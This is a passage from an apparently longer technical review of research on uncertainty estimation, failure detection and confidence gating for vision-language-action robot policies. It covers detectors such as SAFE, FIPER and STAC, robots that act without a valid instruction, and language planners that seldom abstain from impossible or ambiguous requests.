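The threshold also determines the number of alarms, because it marks a tenth of rollouts as low at every stage, whether the robot fails 2% of the time or 50%. OpenVLA failed in 24% of rollouts on the Goal suite, so checking at only one stage would miss more than half of the failures even if every alarm were correct. Repeated checks could catch more failures, but with more false alarms. Zollo and Zemel did not build a detector for nearby objects, and they present only a few rollouts, so the example gives no failure rate or false-alarm rate for the rule.

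### Confidence and the quality of a success

A robot can complete a task badly, for example by dropping an object several times before placing it. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* examines whether uncertainty is higher in such cases. The researchers ran OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and SpatialVLA on four simulated tasks with 500 scenes each. Two engineers watched the 908 successful rollouts and rated each as high, medium or low quality, and a third settled disagreements. $\pi_0$ picked up the object in 161 scenes and SpatialVLA in 191, but the engineers rated 52% of $\pi_0$'s successes as low quality, compared with 15% of SpatialVLA's.

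The researchers then compared the ratings with eight measures of uncertainty. One measure subtracts the average top token probability from one and averages the result over the whole rollout, so it is essentially Zollo and Zemel's score reversed. The table gives this measure's rank correlation with poor quality. A positive number means the robot tended to be less confident when it performed worse, as a user would hope.

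| Task | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$ | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Move one object near another | −0.09 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Put one object in another | too few successes | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Put one object on another | too few successes | −0.66 | 0.33 |

SpatialVLA's confidence was a moderately good guide to performance on every task. $\pi_0$'s confidence ranged from a good guide on some tasks to a misleading one on stacking, where it was higher in the worse attempts. This may be partly because $\pi_0$'s token probabilities come from a stage before the final motion.

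Measures of jerky movement often did better. For $\pi_0$ on the stacking task, sudden changes in the speed of the commanded motion had a correlation of 0.77 with poor quality. But a motionless robot counts as perfectly smooth, so these measures gave almost no uncertainty in some failed rollouts where the robot never moved, perhaps because the model had not located the object. The researchers propose a check for minimal movement to catch such cases.

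Disagreement among repeated outputs was less useful than token probabilities. Each model ran four times on the same input, and in six of the twelve combinations of model and task, the outputs were identical. The repeated runs also added about a second to each OpenVLA decision, which normally takes 0.36 seconds, whereas reading the token probabilities added about 0.01 seconds.

Low-quality successes were hard to tell apart from failures by token uncertainty. When SpatialVLA picked up objects, a high-quality success had lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time, but a low-quality success had lower uncertainty only 52% of the time. A gate based on this score would tend to block clumsy successes along with failures. That may be desirable for fragile objects, since an attempt can count as a success even if the robot drops a bottle twice before racking it.

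### Evidence from real robots

No later study appears to have repeated Zollo and Zemel's measurement on physical robots. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues come closest, using existing recordings of two robot arms. One set contains 532 rollouts in which OpenVLA controlled a WidowX arm and succeeded 46% of the time. The other contains 780 rollouts in which $\pi_0$-FAST, a token-based version of $\pi_0$, controlled a Franka arm. This second set was designed to have equal numbers of successes and failures.

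On held-out tasks, confidence based on average token probability had a Brier score of 0.282 for the WidowX arm and 0.294 for the Franka arm. Always predicting the overall success rate would give about 0.25 for both. A predictor trained on the same probabilities and past outcomes reached 0.192 for the WidowX and 0.228 for the Franka.

The figures for the unadjusted scores are not directly comparable with Zollo and Zemel's. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used the negative logarithm of each token's probability as its risk of failure. This makes little difference for a probability of 0.9, where the risk is 0.105 instead of 0.1. But a probability of 0.2 gives a risk of 1.61 instead of 0.8, which is more than any probability can be and incurs a large penalty in the Brier score. The average probability might have scored better.

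The same researchers tested whether a predictor trained on OpenVLA's simulated rollouts would work on the WidowX arm without further training. Its AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing, and its Brier score was 0.413. The arm, the tasks and the version of OpenVLA all changed at once, so the drop has no single clear cause. It is still a good reason to collect outcomes on the actual robot before trusting a confidence threshold from simulation.

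## Whether low confidence picks out the rollouts that fail

A badly calibrated score can still work as a gate if it reliably shows less confidence in rollouts that fail. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) compared how well 19 scores distinguish failed rollouts from successful ones. They ran OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST on LIBERO's ten long tasks, and a reproduction of $\pi_0$ in SimplerEnv, a simulator modelled on two real robots. They trained their detectors on rollouts from some tasks and tested them on the rest (three of the ten in LIBERO), because a household robot will keep meeting tasks for which nobody has collected failures. They repeated this over three random splits of the tasks.

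### Token probabilities and internal features

Four of the scores are formulas applied to the token probabilities and need no training. SAFE is a small network of one or two layers that takes as input the numbers in the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into tokens or corrections to a chunk. It is trained on rollouts labelled only as successes or failures. One version scores each step separately and adds up the results, and the other keeps a memory of earlier steps. For every method, a rollout's final score is its highest score at any step.

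The table gives the AUROC for failure, first on seen tasks and then on unseen ones.

| Score | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$-FAST | Average over all settings where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable token | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.62 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.44 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.55 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.58 |
| Average token entropy | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.54 |
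| SAFE, adding up steps | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| SAFE, with memory | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.77 |

The token scores were mostly close to guessing. On OpenVLA's seen tasks, the average log-probability did slightly worse than guessing, so the policy tended to be a little more confident in the rollouts that failed. Tang and colleagues found similar results with OpenVLA's average entropy. The averages in the last column cover different sets of models, because the token scores don't apply to flow-matching policies, but this hardly affects the comparison. On OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST alone, the two versions of SAFE average 0.81 and 0.82 on seen tasks and 0.77 and 0.78 on unseen ones.

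The gap suggests that the model contains information about failure that its action probabilities express poorly. In one $\pi_0$-FAST rollout, the robot dropped a pot, and the model's internal features then moved into a region that failed rollouts from other tasks also occupied. A token's probabilities are computed from the last layer, which has 4,096 numbers in OpenVLA. This step can easily lose information, because the output needs only enough detail to choose the next movement.

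Training on robot actions may help create this information. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) compares small networks that estimate task progress from a model's internal activity. The estimates were better when the networks used a VLA model than when they used the corresponding vision-language model, which had never learned to predict actions.

Still, the comparison in *SAFE* is not quite fair, because SAFE learned from labelled failures while the token scores are fixed formulas. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' predictor also learned from such labels, and it did well using only action probabilities. The results are therefore evidence against using raw token probabilities to decide whether a robot should act, but they don't show that the probabilities carry no information about failure.

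Gu and colleagues also tested $\pi_0$-FAST on a real robot arm, using 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each. SAFE again did best. In the two failures they illustrate, though, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. An alarm that late can still be used to call for help, but it is too late for a gate, which has to act before the object slips.

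### Sampled actions and changes of plan

Sampling several actions and measuring their spread predicted failure better than the token probabilities did. With ten samples per step, spread had an average AUROC of 0.71 on both seen and unseen tasks, without any training on failures. Even for OpenVLA, where the samples come from the same token probabilities, it reached 0.63 on seen tasks and 0.65 on unseen ones. One likely reason is that spread accounts for the distance between actions, so it stays low when OpenVLA divides its probability among neighbouring bins.

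Most of the signal seems to have come from the gripper. The spread of the gripper commands alone did as well as the spread of the whole movement, while the spread of positions alone scored only 0.62 on average. Generating ten samples instead of one also slowed $\pi_0$ by a factor of about 1.5 and $\pi_0$-FAST by about 2.2, whereas SAFE added less than a millisecond.

Another approach is to check whether the policy sticks to its plan. Suppose it plans 16 movements, executes eight and then plans again. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a method called STAC that compares them. A single pair of plans could differ simply because there are two good ways around an obstacle, so STAC samples many plans each time and measures the statistical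 distance $D$ between the two sets. The score adds up these distances over the rollout:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(\bar{\pi}_i, \tilde{\pi}_{i+1}),$$

where $\bar{\pi}_i$ is the distribution of the overlapping movements in plan $i$, $\tilde{\pi}_{i+1}$ is their distribution in the next plan, and $j$ is the number of replans so far. Agia sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the final scores of successful rollouts.

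In a simulated task where two mobile robots close a box, STAC flagged 99% of failures and 6% of successes. Some of the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, and the policy succeeded on 41% of those. STAC flagged 7% of these successes, while detectors based on how unfamiliar the images looked flagged all of them. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC flagged eight of ten failures and one of ten successes.

STAC did much worse when the policy failed consistently. In tests where the robots mostly stalled or drifted off course, it caught only 44% of failures. A policy that confidently carries the wine bottle to the wrong shelf makes the same plan again and again, leaving no disagreement between plans for STAC to detect. Agia therefore runs STAC alongside a separate model that monitors the robot's progress.

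All of these were small diffusion policies, and STAC's results on VLA models are mixed. Gu and colleagues tested it with ten samples instead of the original implementation's 256. On $\pi_0$-FAST, its AUROC was 0.83 on seen tasks and 0.85 on unseen tasks, but on $\pi_0$ it was slightly worse than guessing. A simpler version that compares one old plan with one new plan reached 0.68 and 0.69 on $\pi_0$, so the small number of samples may have contributed to STAC's poor result there.

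### Unfamiliar scenes combined with uncertain actions

FIPER, the system introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's actions are uncertain at the same time. Römer, Kobras and colleagues reasoned that this combination is more worrying than either sign alone. A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, and it can hesitate between two good grasps in a familiar one.

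FIPER detects unfamiliar scenes with two networks that read the policy's image features. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to copy the first network's output on scenes from successful rollouts. The second network copies less accurately on scenes unlike those, so its error measures unfamiliarity.

For the actions, FIPER samples a batch of chunks, sorts the predicted gripper positions into bins and computes the entropy. Entropy handles multiple good options better than variance does. Suppose half the samples reach five centimetres to the left of the bottle and half reach five centimetres to the right. The variance is 25 square centimetres and the entropy is one bit. If the samples scatter evenly over eight bins between those two points, the entropy rises to three bits, but the variance falls to about 8 square centimetres, which would wrongly suggest that the policy had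 become more certain.

In five tasks, two of them on real robots, the scene score alone had a balanced accuracy of 67% and the action score alone had 74%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%.) FIPER, which combines the two scores, reached 78%, flagging 91% of failures but also 35% of successes. When either signal alone could trigger the alarm under the same kind of threshold, the system flagged every failure but also 95% of successes.

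If FIPER's rates held for a robot that succeeds in 80 of 100 rollouts, the alarm would stop about 18 of the 20 failures and 28 of the 80 successes. About 54 rollouts would run to the end, and about two of them would fail. The selective risk, or failure rate among the rollouts that run to the end, would drop from 20% to about 3%. That reduction would be worth stopping 28 successful rollouts if the robot were handling a fragile bottle, but not if it were handling a towel.

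Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that scores summed over a whole rollout detect failures largely because failed rollouts last longer. These scores often trigger the alarm late, once the extra length has pushed up the total. FIPER therefore uses only a recent window of steps, whereas STAC and one of the two versions of SAFE sum their scores over the whole rollout.

### Disagreement between models

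The policies that FIPER monitored were each trained for a single task. Its action score did less well on generalist policies in a later test by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, who measure missing knowledge instead. They take one pretrained policy and fine-tune it twice on the same data in different orders. Both copies then receive the same partly refined chunk, and the score compares the corrections they apply:

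$$u(\mathbf{o}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \frac{s}{1-s}\,\bigl\lVert \mathbf{v}_1(\mathbf{A}^{s},\mathbf{o}) - \mathbf{v}_2(\mathbf{A}^{s},\mathbf{o})\bigr\rVert^2.$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 for pure noise toward 1 for a finished chunk, $N$ is the number of refinement steps, and $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ are the two copies' corrections. The weight $s/(1-s)$ makes disagreement count more in later refinement steps. The full method averages over several noise draws and over which copy produces the chunk.

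Tasks with more disagreement had lower success rates for all three policies tested, with rank correlations of 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44. The entropy of sampled chunks, which had tended to be higher when one of these policies succeeded, was a much weaker predictor. Token entropy, which the researchers could measure for just one policy, had a correlation of only 0.10.

Disagreement also helped to detect failures during a rollout. The tests included LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO that varies seven factors, including camera angle and object layout, and a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. Averaged over all environments, balanced accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative. The method raised no alarm on 81% of successful rollouts, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar scenes. These figures imply that it caught only about 63% of failures, so an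 engineer who cares mostly about catching failures might prefer FIPER's trade-off between missed failures and false alarms.

On the real robot, each decision took 1.5 times as long with a second copy as with the policy alone. Using four copies instead of two raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78%, but decisions took 2.5 times as long as with the policy alone. Replacing the second copy with a randomly perturbed version of the first, and using less computation, gave a balanced accuracy of 68% and lengthened each decision by 17%.

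Lee and Har develop that less demanding idea further. They make four altered versions of the policy by adding small random changes to some of its weights, keep those changes fixed for the whole rollout, and measure how much the actions of all five versions, including the original, differ. The robot carries out only the original's actions. If the training data firmly determine what to do, these versions should produce similar actions. The method needs no extra training and no record of failures, only some successful rollouts for setting the threshold.

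$\pi_{0.5}$ was tested on LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects, changes the surroundings or alters the objects' colour, texture or size. When objects were moved, the policy succeeded in only 21% to 44% of rollouts. Disagreement between the altered versions had a higher AUROC than the spread of sampled actions in all three suites with available figures: 0.961 against 0.943 for spatial relationships, 0.640 against 0.484 for different objects, and 0.891 against 0.848 for different goals. The method also had the highest average over all 12 suites. However, the policy fails in 79% of the rollouts with different objects, and a gate built on a score with an AUROC of 0.640 would still let many of those failures through.

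Both methods run the model several times for each decision, but Rao and colleagues propose estimating uncertainty from a single pass. As a flow-matching policy refines noise into a chunk of actions, it follows a nearly straight path when the next movement is obvious, so a strongly curved path may indicate that the policy is uncertain.

### Failures that look calm

The methods described so far raise an alarm when uncertainty is high. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, found that failure can also make a robot's actions less varied than usual. They measured the entropy of the actions a robot had executed over a window of recent steps, which reflects variety over time, unlike the entropy of the token probabilities at one step. They looked at 20 failed rollouts of each of three kinds.

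In a freeze, the robot stalls and the entropy collapses. In a drift, the robot abandons its goal and moves erratically, so the entropy rises above that of successful rollouts. In a phantom grasp, the robot behaves as if it were holding an object it never picked up. The clearest sign of this third failure is a weaker statistical link between the robot's actions and the changes it observes, because the arm keeps carrying out its plan but nothing in the scene moves with it.

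A one-sided threshold on entropy cannot catch both freezes and drifts. Suppose successful rollouts have an entropy between 2 and 4, freezes are near 0.5 and drifts are near 6. An alarm above 4 catches every drift and misses every freeze. If half the failures are of each kind, the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because a random failure is equally likely to rank above or below a random success. An alarm with both an upper and a lower limit would separate the same rollouts perfectly. A mix of freezes and drifts might explain some of the near-chance results for token entropy, although nobody appears to have checked.

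The tests of single measures in *Tri-Info* give some support for this. One detector applied logistic regression to the current entropy, which amounts to a one-sided threshold. Its balanced accuracy was between 86% and 92% for $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and UniVLA, but only 55% for both FLOWER and GR-1. A small network that followed the same entropy over time reached 76% on FLOWER and 85% on GR-1. A mix of freezes and drifts would produce this pattern, but so would failures that show up only as a change during the rollout.

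The complete detector combines the variety of the actions, how well each action predicts the next, and how closely the actions match the observed changes. On the kinds of rollout it was trained on, its balanced accuracy averaged 83%, compared with 82% for SAFE. When Yang and colleagues trained both detectors on $\pi_0$ and applied them to $\pi_{0.5}$, their own detector reached 90% and SAFE fell to 50%, because SAFE had learned the layout of $\pi_0$'s internal features. An engineer who replaces the policy would therefore have to train SAFE again with a new set of failures.

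### Predicting failure from the actions alone

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detector can predict failure from a policy's action outputs. The detector computes two numbers for each new action chunk. The first is the average squared difference between the chunk and the overlapping part of the previous one, much like the simple version of STAC. The second is the overall size of the commanded movements, which is included because oversized corrections often come before a failure. A small network takes the history of both numbers, the elapsed time and the wording of the task, and is trained on rollouts with known outcomes.

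When given only the first quarter of each rollout, ActProbe had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.76 on unseen tasks in four combinations of policy and simulator, and averaged 0.74. The version of SAFE that adds up steps averaged 0.65. On seen tasks, SAFE was still better in two of the five combinations, including OpenVLA on LIBERO, where it scored 0.81 and ActProbe scored 0.76.

Much of this ability comes from the signal itself. In one test on unseen tasks, the squared distance between resampled chunks had an AUROC of 0.68 without any training, and the complete detector reached 0.72. INSIGHT takes a related approach to token-based policies, using sequences of token entropy to learn when the robot should request help. These results fit with the finding by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues that a detector trained on outcomes that follows a policy's outputs over time can extract much more information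 from them than a fixed threshold can.

The results for movement size and learned detectors are weaker evidence for policy confidence as such, because movement size doesn't measure confidence and the detectors need labelled failures, which an engineer lacks on a new task. The real-robot results are also disappointing. Huang, Li and colleagues trained ActProbe in simulation and used it on a humanoid robot with two unfamiliar picking tasks. It judged 6 of 12 rollouts correctly on one task and 5 of 12 on the other, when a coin toss would get 6 right on average. They present this as successful transfer because SAFE got only 2 and 3 right.

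### Changed conditions

Robots often fail because something differs from the training data, but gating on unfamiliarity alone can also stop rollouts that would have succeeded. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) measured how often unfamiliar inputs lead to failure. It tested OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus: background, camera, wording, lighting, image noise, object layout and the robot's starting position. The robot succeeded in 751 of 1,400 rollouts, or 54%.

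A simple classifier given OpenVLA's first image and instruction separated changed from unchanged inputs fairly easily, with an AUROC of 0.945. It detected every camera change but only 61% of layout changes. Predicting which changed rollouts would fail was harder. After 60 movements, a second classifier had an AUROC of 0.850 using the actions so far and the model's internal features, and 0.791 using the actions alone.

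Whether a gate should block every unfamiliar input depends on how bad a failure would be. If the engineer knows only that the input is unfamiliar, each changed rollout has a 54% chance of success, and by Chow's rule the robot should hold still whenever a failure is more than about 2.2 times as bad as holding still. Blocking every changed rollout would therefore be right for the bottle, even though it gives up 751 successes to prevent 649 failures. For the towel, where the loss is 4 for a failure and 2 for holding still, the robot should go ahead.

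Familiar inputs need checking too, because OpenVLA failed in about 17% of rollouts on the unmodified version of these tasks in Zollo and Zemel's tests. The system in *VLA-Scope* gives no failure score when it classifies an input as familiar, so on its own it would allow all of those attempts.

Confidence can also fail to react when conditions change during a task. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its success rate on five long LIBERO tasks from 57% to 17%. They then asked whether any signal could distinguish the last 15 steps before a failure from earlier steps in the same rollout, which is a different question from whether a signal can rank whole rollouts.

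Action uncertainty, measured by how much OpenVLA's actions varied when the image was shifted slightly in several random ways, was no better than guessing at identifying failed rollouts (AUROC 0.496). A logistic regression on one of the model's middle layers reached 0.972. Both here and in *SAFE*, the internal features were informative when the actions were not, but only the internal detector had learned from labelled failures.

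The AUROC of 0.972 probably overstates how well the detector works. Mahato and Ren point out that they trained and tested it on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it may have learned to recognise particular situations. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, and did not retrain the detector, the AUROC dropped to 0.689. Oddly, a third condition, in which they changed the image's colours, produced no failures in 100 rollouts, although OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 with unaltered images.

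None of these experiments used deliberately manipulated inputs. However, Lee and Har describe overconfident failures under ordinary changes, which suggests that confidence could also stay high when inputs are manipulated.

Even the internal detector would have been disruptive as a gate. Mahato and Ren set its threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on unaltered rollouts, and it raised an average of 3.32 warnings per unaltered rollout. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA often failed even when the image was unaltered. They were also short, and together covered 2.6% of steps. But if the robot paused at each warning, it would pause slightly more often than the robot in the earlier example, whose pauses added more loss than the gate could prevent.

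## Instructions that should not be carried out

Failure detectors such as SAFE predict whether a robot will complete its task, which assumes that it has a valid one. Sometimes it doesn't, because the instruction is missing, contradictory or impossible to carry out. If the robot then completes some other task, its movements are unacceptable even if they are smooth.

### Why policies lack a "do not act" option

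OpenVLA can hold a robot arm still. For each of the six dimensions of arm movement, one of its 256 bins represents almost no movement, and the model could choose that bin every time. But behaviour cloning doesn't teach it when to do so, because the demonstrations never show when a robot should not act.

The action probabilities don't supply a reason either, since they only rank movements against each other. They add up to 1 even if every available movement is a bad idea. Suppose a policy gets a kitchen image $o$ and no instruction. If it falls back on what demonstrators usually did in that kitchen, its output is the average

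$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid o, \ell),$$

where $\ell$ runs over the instructions in the training data and $P(\ell \mid o)$ is how often each one accompanied such a scene. If the demonstrators always responded by moving, every term gives holding still a probability near zero, and so does the sum.

A policy can act on images alone. *LangForce* (2026) trained two versions of a VLA model on simulated tabletop tasks, one with the instructions masked and one with them visible. Over 24 test tasks, the version without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the version with them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the model could usually infer the task from the image, and a policy that can do this can also start a task without being asked.

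### Moving without being asked

Jang, Choi and colleagues measured how often this happens by testing six trained policies from five model families in LIBERO-Goal's simulated kitchen. Each policy faced the same 200 starting arrangements with the same random seeds, and only the instruction changed between conditions. A robot counted as holding still if it completed no task, touched nothing and kept its gripper within 5 cm of where it started.

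When given an empty instruction, all six policies moved in every one of the 200 rollouts, and five of them often completed one of the kitchen's ten tasks. The last two columns of the table show the effect of the gate that compares a policy's first action chunk with the chunk it produces for an empty instruction. The inputs without a task are the empty string, "do something" and "xxx".

| Policy | Completes the instructed task | Completes any task when the instruction is empty | Holds still on inputs without a task, with the gate | Completes the instructed task, with the gate |
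|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 99.0–100% | 97.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the researchers | 92.5% | 63.0% | 98.5–100% | 91.5% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.0% | 94.0% | 66.0–100% | 73.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 96.0–100% | 95.5% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

SmolVLA differed from the others only in that it rarely finished anything. With an empty instruction, it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 rollouts. With the instruction "do something", it touched nothing in 153 rollouts, but its arm still typically travelled about 42 cm.

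Each policy favored a different task. The fine-tuned GR00T most often put the wine bottle on the rack, while $\pi_{0.5}$ put the bowl on the plate in 119 of 200 rollouts. These tendencies are stronger than the averaging formula would predict if all ten tasks were equally common in training, when each would occur in about a tenth of rollouts. The usual success rate hides them almost completely because it counts only the task that belongs to the starting arrangement. With an empty instruction, the fine-tuned GR00T completed that task in only 6.5% of rollouts, which suggests the robot did very little, but it completed some task in 63.0%.

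The two versions of GR00T that the researchers tested further did respond to language. When instructed to do a different task in the same kitchen, they completed it in 92.0% and 96.0% of rollouts, compared with 3.0% and 5.0% from the same starts without that instruction. The instruction therefore determined which task the robot performed, but not whether it started.

Impossible instructions didn't stop these two policies either. Six test instructions named objects in the kitchen but described actions the robot can't perform, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither policy held still in any of its 200 rollouts. One completed some task in 61.0% of its rollouts and the other in 73.0%. The fine-tuned version behaved much the same when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, such as a refrigerator, completing a task 63.5% of the time.

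All of this evidence comes from one simulated kitchen, and the results on impossible instructions come from two policies with the same architecture. Unrequested tasks are also easy to complete in this kitchen because ten well-practised ones are always available. In a real home, a robot with no instruction might fumble more and complete fewer tasks, but there is little reason to expect it to stay still.

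### Three attempts to keep the robot still

The simplest remedy was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. It never made any of the six policies hold still. It made three of them perform more unrequested tasks, and it cut SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies apparently treated the sentence as a further description of what to do. Jang, Choi and colleagues tried only one wording, so another might work better.

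The gate did much better. It measures how much the instruction changes the first chunk of $H$ actions:

$$d = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{A_{k,j}(\ell) - A_{k,j}(\varnothing)}{s_j}\right)^2}.$$

Here $A_{k,j}(\ell)$ is dimension $j$ of action $k$ under the given instruction, $A_{k,j}(\varnothing)$ is the same quantity under an empty instruction, and $s_j$ is the usual spread of that dimension. The researchers gave each policy the same instruction ten times with different random noise, measured the distances between the resulting chunks, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those distances. For the fine-tuned GR00T, the threshold was 1.179. The median distance from the output under an empty instruction was 2.670 for ordinary instructions, 0.227 for "do something" and 0.175 for "xxx".

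The gate worked for five of the six policies and wrongly stopped at most 5% of their ordinary rollouts. It failed for $\pi_{0.5}$, stopping 22.0% of ordinary rollouts and allowing 34.0% of those with the instruction "xxx". One of the tasks it wrongly stopped most often was the one the policy tends to do by default. This is a weakness of the method, because if a policy would put the bowl on the plate anyway, instructing it to do so changes very little. Some of the starting arrangements used to set the threshold also appeared in the test, so the results for new scenes could be somewhat worse.

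The gate can't run again at every chunk, because later checks would stop nearly every valid task. Once the gripper is around the bottle, the policy does much the same thing whatever the instruction. When the fine-tuned GR00T was given two different instructions at the first camera image, the distance between the resulting chunks was below the threshold in only 11.1% of cases. By step 75, when the robot had usually touched something, this rose to 94.6%. The researchers did not run the gate on impossible instructions. It would presumably allow any that change the first movement, because it detects whether the words have an effect, not whether the request makes sense.

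The third remedy was to fine-tune GR00T again, replacing 15% of the instructions with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and teaching the policy to hold still in those cases. The researchers did this with three random seeds. Across 1,800 rollouts with inputs that contained no task, the three policies completed nothing and almost never touched anything, and their success on ordinary instructions stayed above 90%. Only one reliably kept its arm in place. The other two drifted because tiny movements added up over 300 steps, and in one condition the arm stayed within 5 cm in only 1.0% of rollouts.

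The training did not change how the policies responded to requests for absent objects. All three policies moved every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of rollouts, about as often as the policy without this training. They had learned to recognise inputs that don't look like instructions, but not instructions the robot can't carry out.

Instead of using the three remedies, an engineer could block movement whenever no command has arrived. That would have prevented the 188 tasks that $\pi_{0.5}$ completed with an empty instruction, but not the 180 it completed after "do something" or the 173 after "xxx". A robot that listens to speech in a busy kitchen could realistically receive inputs like these two.

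### Whether a confidence gate would have helped

Jang, Choi and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results do not show that the policies were confident when they moved without an instruction, or that a confidence gate would have let them move.

A policy can make an important kind of error without any sign of physical difficulty. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed some task in 94.0% of rollouts with an empty instruction and in 96.5% with an ordinary one. A score that predicts whether the arm will succeed at what it is doing should therefore differ little between the two. If action probabilities are high wherever movements are familiar, they would probably also be high in both cases, though nobody appears to have tested this on these policies.

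A gate based on the spread of sampled chunks might still detect an invalid instruction. When the two GR00T policies started twice from the same arrangement with an empty instruction and different random noise, the outcome was the same in only 47% to 65% of cases. If the noise determines which task the robot performs, the sampled chunks might head for different objects, which would increase their spread. But the divergence might appear only after the first chunk, too late for a check before the robot moves. A direct test would take little effort. It would measure the spread on the same 200 starts with and without a valid instruction and compute the AUROC.

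Confidence and the action-difference gate measure different things. If a policy reaches for the bowl with a probability of 0.98 whether or not anyone has said anything, a confidence gate allows the movement, but the action-difference gate blocks it because it doesn't depend on an instruction. If somebody says "put the wine bottle on the rack" and the policy splits its probability evenly between two good grasps, the confidence gate may well block the movement while the action-difference gate allows it.

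### Failing is different from refusing

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested whether robots that don't complete an invalid task have declined it or only appear to have. The researchers rewrote LIBERO instructions so that they contradicted themselves, named absent objects, assumed false spatial relations or asked for something physically impossible. Eight VLA models attempted 1,413 such instructions from five starting arrangements each, and the researchers compared every rollout with one in which the same model followed a valid instruction from the same start.

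All eight models completed the original task less often when the instruction was invalid. OpenVLA's rate fell from 78.7% to 22.5%, while $\pi_{0.5}$'s fell only from 94.5% to 77.2%. On self-contradictory instructions, $\pi_{0.5}$'s rate was 93.8%, only slightly below its 95.0% on the matching valid ones.

OpenVLA's low rate may reflect failed attempts rather than caution. To check, Hou and colleagues looked only at cases where a model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the invalid one. In these cases, the robots still got, on average, 59% to 74% as far toward the original object as they had with the valid instruction, depending on the model. Their movements were only 13% to 37% smaller. In many cases the robot had evidently tried to do the task and failed, which Hou and colleagues call "failed persistence".

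They also compared the arm's path over the first 20 actions. The average similarity in these failures was between 0.653 and 0.845 on a scale where 1 means identical paths, which puts the paths roughly 2 to 4 cm apart. This is weaker evidence than the approach to the object, because both paths start at the same point and the arm doesn't move very far in 20 actions. Some of the instructions also have several steps, only one of which is invalid, so a robot that began normally may have been carrying out a valid step.

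In one version of the experiment, the prompt told the model to check the instruction's premises and not to act if it found a conflict. OpenVLA's completion rate then fell by 5.4 percentage points on invalid tasks and 20.2 points on valid ones. For $\pi_0$-FAST, the reductions were 20.8 and 38.8 points. The prompt mostly made these two models less able to complete tasks, whether valid or not, much as the added sentence did to SmolVLA. The other models changed less or inconsistently.

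### Planners that can decline in words

Some robots use a vision-language model to plan in words before a separate policy moves the arm. A planner of this kind can say that there is no bottle or ask which one is meant. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested how often planners do so. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, pairs 1,250 images from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. The instructions fall into eight categories:

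- **Missing object:** "give me the rubber duck" when there is none.
- **Ambiguous object:** "move the wooden block" when there are several.
- **Underspecified request:** "move that over there" without any gesture or context.
- **Personal preference:** "hand me my favorite drink".
- **Physical impossibility:** putting a keyboard inside a cup.
- **Missing ability:** asking a robot without a sense of smell whether an orange smells bad.
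- **Contradiction:** handing over a block without touching it.
- **False premise:** turning off a monitor that is already off.

The planners seldom abstained. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so most often, on 39.0% of the instructions, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 26.4%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%, and GPT-5.4 on 12.9%. Across the six main models, the abstention rate was 41.3% for missing objects but only 2.6% for ambiguous ones, where the planner usually picked a candidate. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions without reasoning and on 9.8% at the highest setting, possibly because thinking longer helped it find workarounds.

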